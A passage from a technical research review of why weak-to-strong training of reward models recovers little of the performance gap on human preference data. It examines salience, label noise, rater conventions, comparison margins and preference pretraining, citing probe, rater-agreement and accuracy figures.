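so training only the head on human choices *is* a linear probe for preference. The results would need some rescaling, since the ceiling is so much lower. On the language tasks, the base model's probe reached 22 of the 32 points between chance and full finetuning, or about 69%. If a reward model's ceiling is 70%, the same share would put the probe at about 64%. A probe well below that would suggest that preference is less accessible to a base model than the language concepts are, as the salience explanation requires. A probe close to 70% would mean the concept was there all along, and the fault would more likely lie in the weak labels.

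Running the probe again after generative finetuning would test whether salience is why the finetuning worked. If it is, the probe's accuracy should move closer to the ceiling. General adaptation to chat should also make neutral properties easier to read, such as whether an answer contains a list, so probing for one of these would help separate the two explanations. One could also finetune on weak labels and then probe with human choices, as in the third language experiment. If the probe were much more accurate than the student, that would mean the student has a decent representation of preference but doesn't use it in its score.

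*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) argues, however, that high probe accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for a concept to be stored linearly. A probe can miss a linearly stored concept when the model packs many concepts into the same activations, and it can succeed on a representation that isn't strictly linear. The 72% figure is therefore better evidence of how easily a simple classifier can read the answer from the last layer than of what the model knows. That ease is probably more relevant to weak-to-strong training, though finetuning could still use a concept that is clearer in an earlier layer.

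### Probing open models on preference data

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the closest later measurement in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They used two open models, Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-7B, with hundreds of publicly released pretraining snapshots. They trained a student from each snapshot on labels from a 1-billion-parameter supervisor and measured how well it predicted human or constitution-based preferences. One dataset covered helpfulness and the other harmlessness, with 4,000 comparisons for training the student. They also fitted a linear probe to the last layer of each snapshot using correct labels.

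Students that started from very early snapshots did badly. Their accuracy then rose as pretraining went on, and later levelled off and fluctuated. Probe accuracy followed much the same path. Over the first 50 snapshots, Yao and colleagues calculated R², the share of the variation in student accuracy that a straight-line fit accounts for, first using probe accuracy and then using the ordinary evaluation loss:

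| Model and data | R² with probe accuracy | R² with evaluation loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia, helpfulness | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Pythia, harmlessness | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| OLMo, helpfulness | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| OLMo, harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.35 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that the probe is substantially more predictive, which is true in three of the four cases, with a tie in the fourth. This is the best evidence so far that how easily preference can be read from a model's internals is related to how well weak labels work on it.

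Much of the correlation may well come from the choice of snapshots, though. Early in pretraining, nearly everything about a model improves at once, so any two abilities will correlate. A better test would be whether the probe still predicts student accuracy among mature models, where both have levelled off, but the reported correlations don't cover that range. Yao and colleagues also say the student's accuracy comes from a linear head on a frozen model. If only the head was trained, the student was itself a linear probe with worse labels, so some of the correlation is built in. They measure the student's accuracy rather than its PGR, so a snapshot that is better at the task will look better at weak-to-strong generalization.

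The paper's theory is useful for a different reason, which is that it splits salience into two parts. It treats an example as a random vector x with one direction v along which examples vary more than usual. Pretraining finds this direction. The concept that the trainer wants depends on a possibly different direction v*:

x ~ N(0, I + λvvᵀ), y = f(v* · x), ρ = |v · v*|

Here λ is how strongly the main direction stands out, and ρ is how well it matches the concept, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. In simulations, training on weak labels helped the student outperform its supervisor only when both were large enough. When λ was close to zero, pretraining couldn't find the direction, so even a close match to the concept didn't help. A student that started close to the concept quickly overtook the supervisor, then stopped improving at a level set by the errors in the weak labels.

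On this picture, generative finetuning could help by raising λ, because training on several answers of different quality to the same question could lead a model to represent quality more strongly. Finetuning would do less for ρ, the match between what the text makes prominent and what ChatGPT's raters chose. This extrapolates from a very simple model, but it would explain why the step brought a real improvement and still left most of the gap open. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) offers another theory in which weak labels draw out features that the strong model already has. It assumes that the strong model has learned the relevant subspace for each task from pretraining, which is the point in dispute for human preferences.

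### Salient compared with what?

Some evidence suggests that large base models have a usable concept of a better answer even without generative finetuning. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) had a pretrained 70-billion-parameter Llama model label comparisons itself. Their algorithm searches for the labels that the model can best predict from one another, and rules out contradictions such as preferring A to B and B to A. Finetuning on these labels gave 68.0% accuracy on Alpaca, a public dataset of instructions with paired answers, while finetuning on the dataset's human labels, one per comparison, gave 65.5%. Accuracy was measured against the majority vote of four people.

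This counts against the strong version of the salience explanation, in which human preference is foreign to a pretrained model. It doesn't settle whether that version held in 2023, because the model is newer and the researchers couldn't check whether its pretraining data included the public comparisons. Using a Claude model and private production data, they did get an assistant of similar quality, so contamination is unlikely to be the full explanation. The Alpaca raters' preferences may also have matched the model's default judgments of answer quality more closely than those of ChatGPT's raters did.

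The same work includes a test in which salience fails by design. The researchers made pairs of poems and labeled as better whichever one mentioned the sun. The algorithm did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. A linear probe trained on correct labels would presumably have solved this task, since a mention of the sun is easy to detect. So a concept can be easy to read from a model without being the model's default meaning of "better". Weak labels fall between these two cases. They indicate the intended concept unreliably, and the model's default meaning determines the rest.

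Other salient features also matter. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several methods that work without labels for the task itself, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and political statements that varied in both truth and political leaning. Most methods sorted the statements by leaning even when the prompt was about truth. When the researchers added irrelevant features to math solutions, such as a character who agrees with one of the solutions, the most salient features hurt the methods' performance most.

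A weak reward model gives the student at least some labels for the task. But the student could easily learn length, formatting or a confident tone instead of preference, since these correlate with what the supervisor rewards. Generative finetuning might make these features more salient too, because knowing that an answer is a long bulleted list helps in predicting its next word. For the finetuning to raise the PGR, preference had to become more salient relative to these features, and nobody has measured by how much.

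Le and colleagues and Wen and colleagues both trained weak-to-strong reward models on public preference data in 2026, and neither group included generative finetuning among its baselines. Le and colleagues started their Llama students from instruction-tuned models, which had already been trained on many assistant answers, and their own method keeps the student's representations close to their starting point. The four methods that Wen and colleagues tuned by hand for their automated-researcher project all work on the labels or on prompting. Neither project therefore replicated generative finetuning, the one step that clearly helped on ChatGPT's data. A useful replication would start from a true base model, apply generative finetuning to the supervisor as well, and add a run finetuned on unrelated chat.

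## Noisy and systematic errors in comparison labels

People often disagree about which of two chatbot answers is better, so noisy labels are an obvious possible cause of the weak gains on preference data, but nobody seems to have published this argument for weak-to-strong reward models. Burns and colleagues listed how much errors in the weak labels matter as an open question, separate from the poor reward-model result.

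Label noise can be random, as when a rater misreads an answer, or consistent, as when a rater always prefers bullet points. The two kinds affect a student model in nearly opposite ways.

### How often raters agree

| Comparisons | Who judged them | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| InstructGPT, training raters | contractors who had passed a screening test | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT, held-out raters | contractors from the same vendors, no screening | 77.3% |
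| Earlier summarization work | pairs of researchers | 73% |
| Anthropic's 2022 assistant | researchers and crowdworkers | about 63% |
| MultiPref, 10,000 pairs | four raters per pair | κ = 0.268 |
| HelpSteer2, 12,000 pairs | three to five raters per pair | κ = 0.389 |

The first three figures come from Ouyang and colleagues, who considered them quite high. The fourth comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), where Anthropic researchers called it poor. They had chosen crowdworkers for writing quality and never filtered them by agreement.

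*Diverging Preferences* (2024) gives the last two as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. With two equally likely choices, 72.6% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.45 and 63% gives about 0.26, so the newer datasets are probably no cleaner than the older ones. The comparison is rough because the published kappas are weighted to count strong disagreements more heavily than mild ones.

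Many disagreements between raters aren't accidental errors. Raters disagreed about which answer was better on 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, excluding pairs on which every rater had only a slight preference or none.

### Noise in the test labels

Suppose each pair has a correct choice and each rater independently gets it wrong with probability e. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − e)² + e². Under these assumptions, 72.6% agreement implies an error rate of about 16%, and 63% agreement implies about 25%.

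Now score a model against these labels. If its true accuracy is a, it matches the label when the model and the rater are both right or both wrong:

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

The noise adds the same constant e to every model's score and shrinks every difference between models by the same factor, 1 − 2e. In the PGR the constant cancels in the subtractions, and the factor cancels in the division:

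PGR = (1 − 2e)(student − weak) / [(1 − 2e)(ceiling − weak)] = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

With e = 25%:

| | True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak supervisor | 70% | 60% |
| Strong student | 73% | 61.5% |
| Strong ceiling | 80% | 65% |
| Gap between supervisor and ceiling | 10 points | 5 points |
| PGR | 30% | 30% |

So random errors in the test labels don't change the PGR, but they make it harder to measure. Suppose there are 2,000 test pairs, and the student and supervisor disagree on 15% of them. The standard error of the difference between their accuracies is about √(0.15 / 2000), or 0.9 points, with or without noise. But the noise halves the student's measured gain, from 3 points to 1.5. If the gap between the supervisor and the strong ceiling is treated as known exactly, a 95% interval for the PGR runs from about 13% to 47% with clean labels, and from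 about −4% to 64% with noisy ones. Recovering the lost precision would take four times as many test pairs, since 1/(1 − 2e)² = 4.

In one of the settings that Le and colleagues tested, where the gap was close to zero, the PGR came out at 1,537.5%.

Random noise in the test labels should scatter PGR measurements on both sides of the true value, so it doesn't explain why PGR stayed low on the ChatGPT data across many sizes of supervisor and student. If all the pairings shared one test set, though, their errors are correlated, and the consistent results are weaker evidence against noise as the cause than they seem.

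### Noise in the training labels

Reward models can tolerate many random errors in their training labels. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) flipped a growing share of the labels at random, and accuracy held up until 30% to 40% of them were wrong.

If people would choose answer 2 with probability p, and each label is flipped at random with probability e below 50%, then a label favors answer 2 with probability e + p(1 − 2e). This is closer to 50% than p is, but on the same side. With enough data, the model therefore ranks the answers in the same order but with less confidence. Random flips mainly increase the amount of data needed. For close calls, n noisy comparisons carry about as much information as n(1 − 2e)² clean ones, so with e = 25% a dataset is about as informative as a clean one a quarter of its size.

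*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. Noise hurt the finished language models, and some widely used regularization methods failed to repair the damage, but selecting training data by confidence helped. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because a reward model can keep most of its accuracy while its scores get worse in ways that matter once another model is trained to maximize them.

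The effect of training noise on the PGR is harder to predict. The ceiling model trains directly on human labels, but the student trains only on the supervisor's labels, so noise in the human labels can affect it only through the supervisor. If noise lowered the ceiling by two points in the example above and changed nothing else, the PGR would rise from 3/10 to 3/8.

Human label noise might still matter, however, because it reaches the student through the supervisor. When people label some pairs at random, their errors follow no pattern, and the ceiling model can average them out. The supervisor also trains on noisy labels, but it learns a slightly wrong scoring rule and applies it consistently, giving similar pairs similar wrong labels. The student therefore trains on systematic errors. This seems to be the best version of the noise explanation, because it predicts a low PGR specifically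 on data where people disagree. The size of the effect is unknown, but randomly flipping labels only in the supervisor's half of the data would measure it.

### Noise concentrated on hard pairs

The cancellation in the PGR needs e to be the same for every pair, which is unrealistic. Raters rarely disagree when one answer is gibberish, and often do when both answers are good. Suppose half of the test pairs are easy and free of noise, while raters get 40% of the hard ones wrong:

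| | Easy half | Hard half | All pairs, true | All pairs, measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak supervisor | 80% | 60% | 70% | 66% |
| Strong student | 81% | 65% | 73% | 67% |
| Strong ceiling | 90% | 70% | 80% | 72% |
| PGR | 10% | 50% | 30% | 17% |

The student does well on the hard pairs, but the noise there hides most of its gain, and the measured PGR falls from 30% to 17%. If the student had recovered 50% on the easy half and 10% on the hard half, the same noise would have raised the PGR to 43%. In general, the measured PGR is a weighted average of the PGRs of the different groups of pairs, and the weight of a group is

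(its share of the pairs) × (1 − 2e) × (its true gap between supervisor and ceiling)

So noise on hard pairs can produce a low PGR if those are the pairs on which students outperform their supervisors. This is plausible because a large model's extra knowledge should matter most on pairs that are hard for a small model.

In the extreme case, however, people agree unanimously on some pairs and toss a coin on the rest. Agreement of 72.6% would then mean that 45% of pairs are unanimous and 55% are toss-ups, and no model could score above 72.6%. (With noise spread evenly, the maximum would be 84%.) Toss-ups have zero weight in the PGR, so it describes only the unanimous pairs. The illustrative figures used earlier for the ChatGPT data were 62% for the supervisor, 62.8% for the student and 70% for the ceiling, which correspond to about 77%, 78% and 94% on the unanimous pairs. The student would still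 have recovered only a tenth of the gap on pairs where everybody agrees.

Noise can therefore hide gains only on pairs where one answer is better but raters have trouble identifying it. Scoring all three models separately on the unanimous pairs of a dataset such as MultiPref would show whether this is happening.

Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, trained strong models on weak labels for public helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They then measured the share of the strong model's errors in which it was confidently wrong while the weak model was unsure, with a preference probability close to 50%. They call these cases "blind-spot deception", though the measure involves no intent to deceive. Variation in the strong model's confidence scores was the best predictor of these cases among the quantities tested.

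An error here means disagreeing with the human label. If small models are unsure about the same pairs that human raters disagree on, then in some of these confident errors the strong model may be right, or neither answer may be better. Osooli and colleagues' measure can't distinguish these cases from real mistakes.

### Which errors the student copies

Burns and colleagues ran several experiments on artificial label errors, all of them on language tasks. In the cleanest, they took one model's internal representation of a set of science questions and trained simple linear classifiers on it. The supervisors saw only the first k features of the representation, and the student saw all of them, so the student could reproduce any supervisor exactly. They compared three kinds of label:

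- With the supervisors' own labels, the student barely improved on its supervisor. The two agreed far more often than the supervisor was right, so the student had learned the errors.
- With correct labels that the researchers flipped at random until they were only as accurate as the supervisors', the student did much better than its labels.
- With the labels of a 300-feature supervisor plus random flips, the student came out close to the accuracy of the 300-feature supervisor before the flips.

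In the last result, the student removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones. This result is the most useful for preference data, where the weak labels presumably contain both.

The researchers then went back to finetuning and made several sets of labels for each dataset, all with the same error rate as a real weak supervisor. One set had errors at random, another on the longest examples, another on the shortest, and others on the examples where the strong ceiling model was least confident or most confidently correct. The PGR varied widely between the sets despite their equal error rates. The student quickly learned the errors on the longest examples, but with random errors it often kept improving throughout training.

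The most extreme test made copying trivial by adding a sentence with the weak supervisor's answer to every prompt. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046, though the loss still produced real gains on several tasks.

A weak reward model that favors long answers closely resembles this last setup. The student can see the length of every answer, so the supervisor's bias is almost as easy to read as a label in the prompt. Random errors, by contrast, are harmless. In 2023, Burns and colleagues treated the weak labels as if their errors were random, using a loss function built to tolerate such errors, and found no improvement over the ordinary loss. They also added random noise to the weak labels, which reduced the student's imitation of its supervisor early in training but didn't improve its final performance.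 They didn't tune these methods carefully, so the failures are only weak evidence.

These experiments suggest that the noise explanation depends on how easily a student can copy the weak labels, and low agreement among human raters is weak evidence of that. The 2023 paper does not include artificial-error tests for comparisons, but one would be easy to run on public data. It would need three sets of labels with equal accuracy: one from a real weak reward model, one with random flips, and one that is wrong whenever the shorter answer is the correct choice.

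### Rater conventions

Raters share habits and follow instructions, which affect their labels in consistent ways that are separate from response quality. The ceiling model learns these patterns from thousands of human choices, but the student can learn them only if the weak supervisor did.

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues told raters to prioritize helpfulness to the user when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. If a prompt asked for something risky, the same rater could correctly choose one answer under the first instruction and the other under the second. A student could understand both answers perfectly and still not know which instruction applied.

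If this explanation is right, the student cannot close part of the gap between supervisor and ceiling, however salient its concept of a good answer is. The supervisor trains on human labels, so it will learn simple conventions, such as a preference for long answers or lists. It is more likely to miss subtle ones, such as when an answer should admit uncertainty, and the student would then learn the simple conventions without the subtle ones.

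Ouyang and colleagues give a rough idea of the size of the effect. They split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the unseen group and 72.4% on the groups used for training, so about 2.8 points came from the tastes of particular raters. If the ceiling is 70%, the supervisor 62% and the student 62.8%, subtracting those points from the ceiling raises the PGR from 10% to only 15%. But all five groups followed the same written instructions, so the 2.8 points leave out any conventions that all the raters learned from the instructions. For the PGR to reach 40%, conventions would have to account for 6 of the 8 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, which seems like a lot.

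Generative finetuning is further evidence that raters' conventions don't fully explain the small gains. It raised the PGR by 10 to 20 points using text with no record of which answers people chose. Such text can't directly teach a student the raters' rules, though it might do so indirectly if some of the answers came from models already trained on human feedback.

Raters can also make the same mistake. Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work, although the researchers had told them that lying isn't helpful. On pairs like these, e is above 50%, so 1 − 2e is negative and a student's measured accuracy falls when it prefers the honest answer.

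*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example of both random and shared errors. Crowdworkers and researchers agreed 63% of the time, but training averaged out much of the disagreement. The preference model scored 86% on a separate set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, where people averaged 75%. The model was still confidently wrong on three comparisons, and each time it preferred a thorough, sophisticated-sounding but misleading answer to one that admitted not knowing.

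Conventions can also differ between raters, and methods for cleaning up noise don't help much with that. *PrefMoE* (2026) used simulated movement tasks and increased the pool of annotators from 10 to 100 while holding the number of comparisons fixed. A method that filters out corrupted labels got notably worse as the pool grew, because the annotators disagreed over what they wanted rather than making errors. A model with several specialized parts, each free to learn a different set of preferences, performed about as well with the larger pool.

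Chatbot reward models have a similar weakness. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 of them on 1,097 cases built around differing preferences rather than a single universal one. The best model gave its top score to the right answer only 49.27% of the time. Part of a ceiling model's advantage over its student may therefore be knowledge of one group's preferences, which wouldn't carry over to other people.

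### Margins, connectivity and preference strength

Some comparisons are more informative than others, which is another reason preference labels might be harder to learn from than yes/no questions. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, trace the difficulty to two quantities.

The margin is the true difference in score between the two answers in a comparison. A model ranks a pair correctly whenever its error in estimating the margin is smaller than the margin. Suppose a weak supervisor always adds 0.5 to its score for the longer answer. If the shorter answer is better by 2 points, the supervisor still ranks the pair correctly. If the shorter answer is better by only 0.3, the supervisor gets the pair wrong every time.

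Close comparisons may be a large part of why preference data gave such poor results. A right answer to a science question is usually clearly better than a wrong one, while two answers from a competent chatbot may differ only slightly. When the answers are that close, a small bias in the supervisor flips many more labels, and a student can copy these errors because they are consistent. This explanation is an inference from the theory, and Pukdee and colleagues didn't study weak supervisors.

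The other quantity is connectivity, which measures whether the training comparisons can tell apart scoring rules that matter at test time. For two candidate rules f and g, it compares

(how differently f and g judge the training pairs) / (how differently they score the test answers)

and takes the lowest value over all f and g. If every training pair had two answers of equal length, a rule that rewards length and one that ignores it would fit the data equally well. They would still disagree on new answers. Connectivity would be low, and more labels of the same kind wouldn't fix it.

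In simulations with 16 items, Pukdee and colleagues kept the ranking of the items but spread their scores out evenly, which made the smallest margins larger. Accuracy rose, mostly when training data was scarce. Choosing comparisons for better connectivity also helped, but only when the margins were already large enough.

They then trained four linear reward heads on a frozen 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each with 10,000 pairs from a different public dataset, and tested all four on UltraFeedback. Another reward model provided the test labels.

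| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The two datasets with many safety comparisons have large margins but connect poorly to a test of general instructions. SHP connects best, but UltraFeedback does better because its margins are larger. This evidence is suggestive at best, since there are only four datasets and one of them matches the test.

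Connectivity probably can't explain a low PGR by itself. The student and the ceiling train on the same pairs, so poor coverage should hold both back. Small margins hurt the student more, because they determine how many of the supervisor's labels are wrong.

Pukdee and colleagues also studied choices that no single score per answer can reproduce, as when people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Training then produces the scores that fit those choices most closely. In their simulation, the error in the predicted probabilities stayed at about 6.6 points even with 131,072 comparisons, against 2.8 points when a single score could fit the choices. A mixture of raters with different tastes could produce such data, but both the student and the ceiling use one score per answer, so the misfit would affect both.

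An ordinary comparison also records only which answer won. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) try to recover how strongly the person preferred it. People tend to decide faster when their preference is strong, so the method groups comparisons, for example by rater, and sorts each group by response time. Training then encourages larger score differences for faster choices. On three simulated datasets, two with about 8% of choices wrong and one with none, the method needed 61% to 83% of the data to match ordinary training. Agreement among several raters can replace response time.

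In weak-to-strong training, the student already gets something like the strength of each preference, because its weak labels are probabilities, while the ceiling model learns only which response people chose. Missing information about strength therefore can't explain why the student does worse than the ceiling. A ceiling model that also learned from the strength of people's preferences would probably be more accurate, which would make the same student's PGR even lower.

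## Starting the reward model from a better checkpoint

Every student in the 2023 experiment began as a base model with a new scoring head, but Burns and colleagues note that developers normally finetune a model on demonstrations first. If pretraining alone leaves a model poorly prepared to learn what people want from an assistant, starting from a better checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training) should help.

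The four most relevant studies, from 2021 to 2026, all used human labels or labels that the researchers treated as correct for training, rather than a weaker model's predictions. Their results therefore apply more directly to the weak supervisor and the strong ceiling than to the student.

### What a new scoring head does to the model

A new head starts with weights unrelated to the task. Gradients pass through it into the layers below, so early in training those layers adapt to an arbitrary head and may lose useful features from pretraining. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding et al., 2024) cites theoretical work in which this distortion hurts accuracy on out-of-distribution data.

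One known fix is to train the new head alone on the frozen model before finetuning everything. Burns and colleagues tried this and saw no improvement over naive finetuning. Stronger weight decay, dropout, weight averaging and low-rank updates, which restrict how far each layer can move, didn't help either. These were preliminary runs without careful tuning, and the paper doesn't break them down by task, so they are weak evidence that the new head wasn't holding the students back.

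Yang and colleagues also measured how much an instruction-tuned model already contains. They froze Gemma 2B, a small Google model that had already learned to follow instructions, and trained only a new head on public preference comparisons:

| Training pairs | Head only | Whole model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40,000 | 63.9% | 68.8% |
| 400,000 | 63.8% | 72.1% |

Ten times more data did not help the frozen model, so its features were probably the limit. Training the head alone gave 74% of full finetuning's improvement over the 50% expected from guessing in the smaller run, and 62% in the larger one. Linear probes gave 69% on the 2023 language tasks, so preference was about as easy to read from this model as the language concepts were from OpenAI's base models.

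The comparison is rough because this head was nonlinear and the Gemma model is tiny. A much lower score from the base version of the same model would support the poor-start explanation, but Yang and colleagues didn't test the base version.

### Pretraining on forum votes

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, added a stage between ordinary pretraining and preference training. The model first learns to score text from millions of public comparisons, then finetunes on a small set of comparisons for the real target. The Anthropic team called this preference model pretraining and built the data from three sources:

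- **Stack Exchange**, a group of question-and-answer sites, gave 5.8 million pairs. An answer's score was log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded, plus 1 if the person who asked had accepted it. Seven upvotes make a score of 3, or 4 for an accepted answer. Each pair joined two answers with different scores.
- **Reddit** gave 1.1 million pairs of comments, with the more upvoted comment as the better one.
- **Wikipedia** gave 1.4 million pairs, each showing a passage before and after an editor reverted suspected vandalism.

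Askell and colleagues tried this extra stage on models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, then finetuned them on seven datasets with correct labels, including human comparisons of summaries. With 500 finetuning pairs, the stage clearly improved models above about a billion parameters but did not help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the large models still improved, but by less.

So forum votes mostly make up for a shortage of good labels, whereas a weak-to-strong student has plenty of labels, many of them wrong. The pattern by size is more encouraging, because it suggests a large student could gain from the votes while a very small supervisor would gain nothing.

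Pretraining transferred better when the researchers discarded part of the ranking. Instead of training the model to score answer A above answer B, they trained it to score "A, tagged good" above "A, tagged bad", and "B, tagged bad" above "B, tagged good". This raised accuracy by about 5 points after finetuning on 500 pairs and 2 points after finetuning on 5,000. They suspect that a model which has learned one community's ranking has to unlearn it where the target ranking differs.

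To check, they ranked a list of arbitrary symbols, pretrained models on increasingly scrambled versions of the ranking, and finetuned them on the original. Past a certain amount of scrambling, the pretrained models did worse than models with no pretraining. Pretraining on forum votes would therefore help with ChatGPT's comparisons only if forum users and OpenAI's raters like roughly the same things.

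The stage also needed a text-prediction loss on the better answer of each pair:

loss = λ · (preference loss) + μ · (text-prediction loss on the better answer)

Pretraining with only the preference loss helped when finetuning data was very scarce, but soon hurt as the amount of data grew. Pretraining with only the text loss made almost no difference, while using both losses helped consistently. Askell and colleagues think the preference loss by itself teaches trivial features such as length and word frequency.

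The text-only result seems inconsistent with OpenAI's generative step, which helped without using any preferences. One difference is that OpenAI's text came from the target comparisons, while the 2021 text came from Reddit and the target comparisons covered summaries and everyday situations.

### Right answers and better answers

Another experiment by Askell and colleagues may help explain why weak-to-strong gains were so much smaller on preferences than on the language tasks. They trained some models only to imitate good answers, then ranked new answers by the probability those models assigned them. They trained others as reward models, on pairs of good and bad answers. The two methods did about equally well on tasks with a right and a wrong answer, such as whether code passes its tests. Training on pairs did far better on tasks where answers vary in quality by degree.

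Learning to predict text thus seems to give a model most of what it needs to tell right from wrong, but much less of what it needs to judge degrees of quality. The same split appeared in 2023, when yes/no language tasks went well and preferences went badly. If this is right, demonstrations, a form of imitation, can only partly prepare a model to score answers.

Two of the 22 language datasets OpenAI used in 2023 could test this idea. HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a scene, and an ethics dataset on how pleasant a situation is were also on Askell and colleagues' list of better-or-worse tasks. If the idea is right, PGR should be low on both. But Burns and colleagues replaced the dataset names in their plots with random numbers for confidentiality, so readers can't tell which curves belong to these two.

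### Fifteen million votes

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, scaled preference pretraining to 15 million Stack Exchange pairs and to Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They first compared data sources by training a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each. One test was to predict votes on Chatbot Arena, where visitors choose between two chatbots' answers. The model trained on Stack Exchange predicted 62.8% of these votes correctly, compared with 60.2% for Quora and 55.1% for Reddit.

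A model trained only on votes about mathematics answers scored 62.9% at predicting choices between chatbot answers, about as well as some of the 2023 weak supervisors did on OpenAI's data. This favors the view that a pretrained model has already learned something general about what makes an answer better, and that training on comparisons about almost any subject can elicit it.

Training on more votes soon stopped helping on tests of what people or AI judges prefer, where the loss levelled off or rose. The loss kept falling on tests with planted errors or off-topic answers and, for the largest model, on questions with a checkable answer.

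Wang and colleagues suspect a conflict over style, because the model came to rely less on length and formatting while the crowd continued to favor them. When they controlled for style, the 72-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion one on the human test sets, but more votes still didn't help.

In their analysis of length, the model was right very early in training on 82% of the pairs in which people had chosen the longer answer, but on only 57% of those in which they had chosen the shorter one. The second figure then rose slowly. Throughout training, the model's predictions tracked length more closely than people's votes did, though the gap shrank with more data and larger models. A small reward model trained on relatively few comparisons is therefore likely to overrate long answers, and a student it supervises can easily copy that error.

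To see whether the votes help later training, Wang and colleagues finetuned models on three further datasets, which they describe as human preferences. The smallest and the largest gave these accuracies, with a control for style:

| Finetuning data | Model size | Chatbot Arena choices, without → with votes | Correct code, without → with votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HelpSteer2, about 7,000 pairs | 7B | 63.3% → 64.9% | 57.7% → 61.0% |
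| HelpSteer2, about 7,000 pairs | 72B | 64.8% → 66.7% | 60.8% → 69.3% |
| RLHFlow, about 800,000 pairs | 7B | 66.2% → 66.8% | 65.4% → 67.8% |
| RLHFlow, about 800,000 pairs | 72B | 68.1% → 68.9% | 72.2% → 73.5% |

The gains on human choices are between 0.6 and 1.9 points. (The paper reports relative gains, so its figure of 2.5% is 1.6 points.) The gains on judging code are much larger, at least with little finetuning data. Starting from a better checkpoint seems to help a reward model judge correctness more than taste, and ChatGPT's comparisons presumably involve a lot of taste.

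Finetuning also undid some of what the model had learned from the votes. On a test in which one answer contains an inserted factual error, its accuracy fell from about 90% before finetuning to between 79% and 85% afterwards, depending on the model and the dataset. If ordinary labels can undo some of what a model has learned, weak labels probably can too, and they would push it towards the supervisor's mistakes.

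### Keeping a text-prediction loss during preference training

Yang and colleagues bring the text loss into the final stage, where the reward model learns from the target comparisons. Their model keeps its original output layer next to the new scoring head, and both read the same internal state. The loss is

loss = (1 − α) · (preference loss) + α · (text loss)

The most stable version of the text loss simply makes the preferred answer more probable. This should stop preference training from wrecking the features that pretraining built, while also adapting the model to the new text. Starting from the same Gemma 2B model, accuracy changed as follows:

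| Test set | 400,000 pairs, without → with text loss | 40,000 pairs, without → with text loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same source as training | 72.1% → 73.2% | 68.8% → 71.5% |
| HHH-Alignment, out-of-distribution | 73.4% → 79.8% | 70.3% → 78.7% |
| MT-Bench, out-of-distribution | 71.2% → 73.4% | 69.1% → 73.0% |

The gains are larger out-of-distribution and with less data. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and 40,000 pairs, the average score on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, rose from 68.2% to 78.3%. The 2023 PGR figures come from in-distribution tests, where the text loss helps least. Still, even 1 to 3 points would be large relative to the gap of about 8 points between supervisor and ceiling, if the student gained them and the supervisor didn't.

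The text loss trains on the preferred answer, which the weak supervisor chooses in weak-to-strong training. In the wool jumper example, the student would learn to write the hot-wash advice as well as score it highly. Applying the text loss to both answers, as OpenAI's generative step did, would be safer.

One of Yang and colleagues' experiments looks like weak-to-strong training because it used labels from another model. A 7-billion-parameter reward model labeled 20,000 comparisons, and the researchers flipped 25% of the labels at random. They then trained new reward models of 2 and 7 billion parameters, used them to pick the best of many answers, and had the original reward model grade the picks. The text loss still worked well, while most other methods overfitted to the noise.

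But the labeling model was at least as large as the models it taught, and the experiment took that model's judgment as the truth. The added errors were also random, unlike those of a real weak supervisor.

### What a reward model inherits from its base model

Starting from a better checkpoint can also give a reward model unintended preferences. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading reward models, each built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each model scored a long list of possible answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while models built on Gemma did so for words about relationships, such as "friends".

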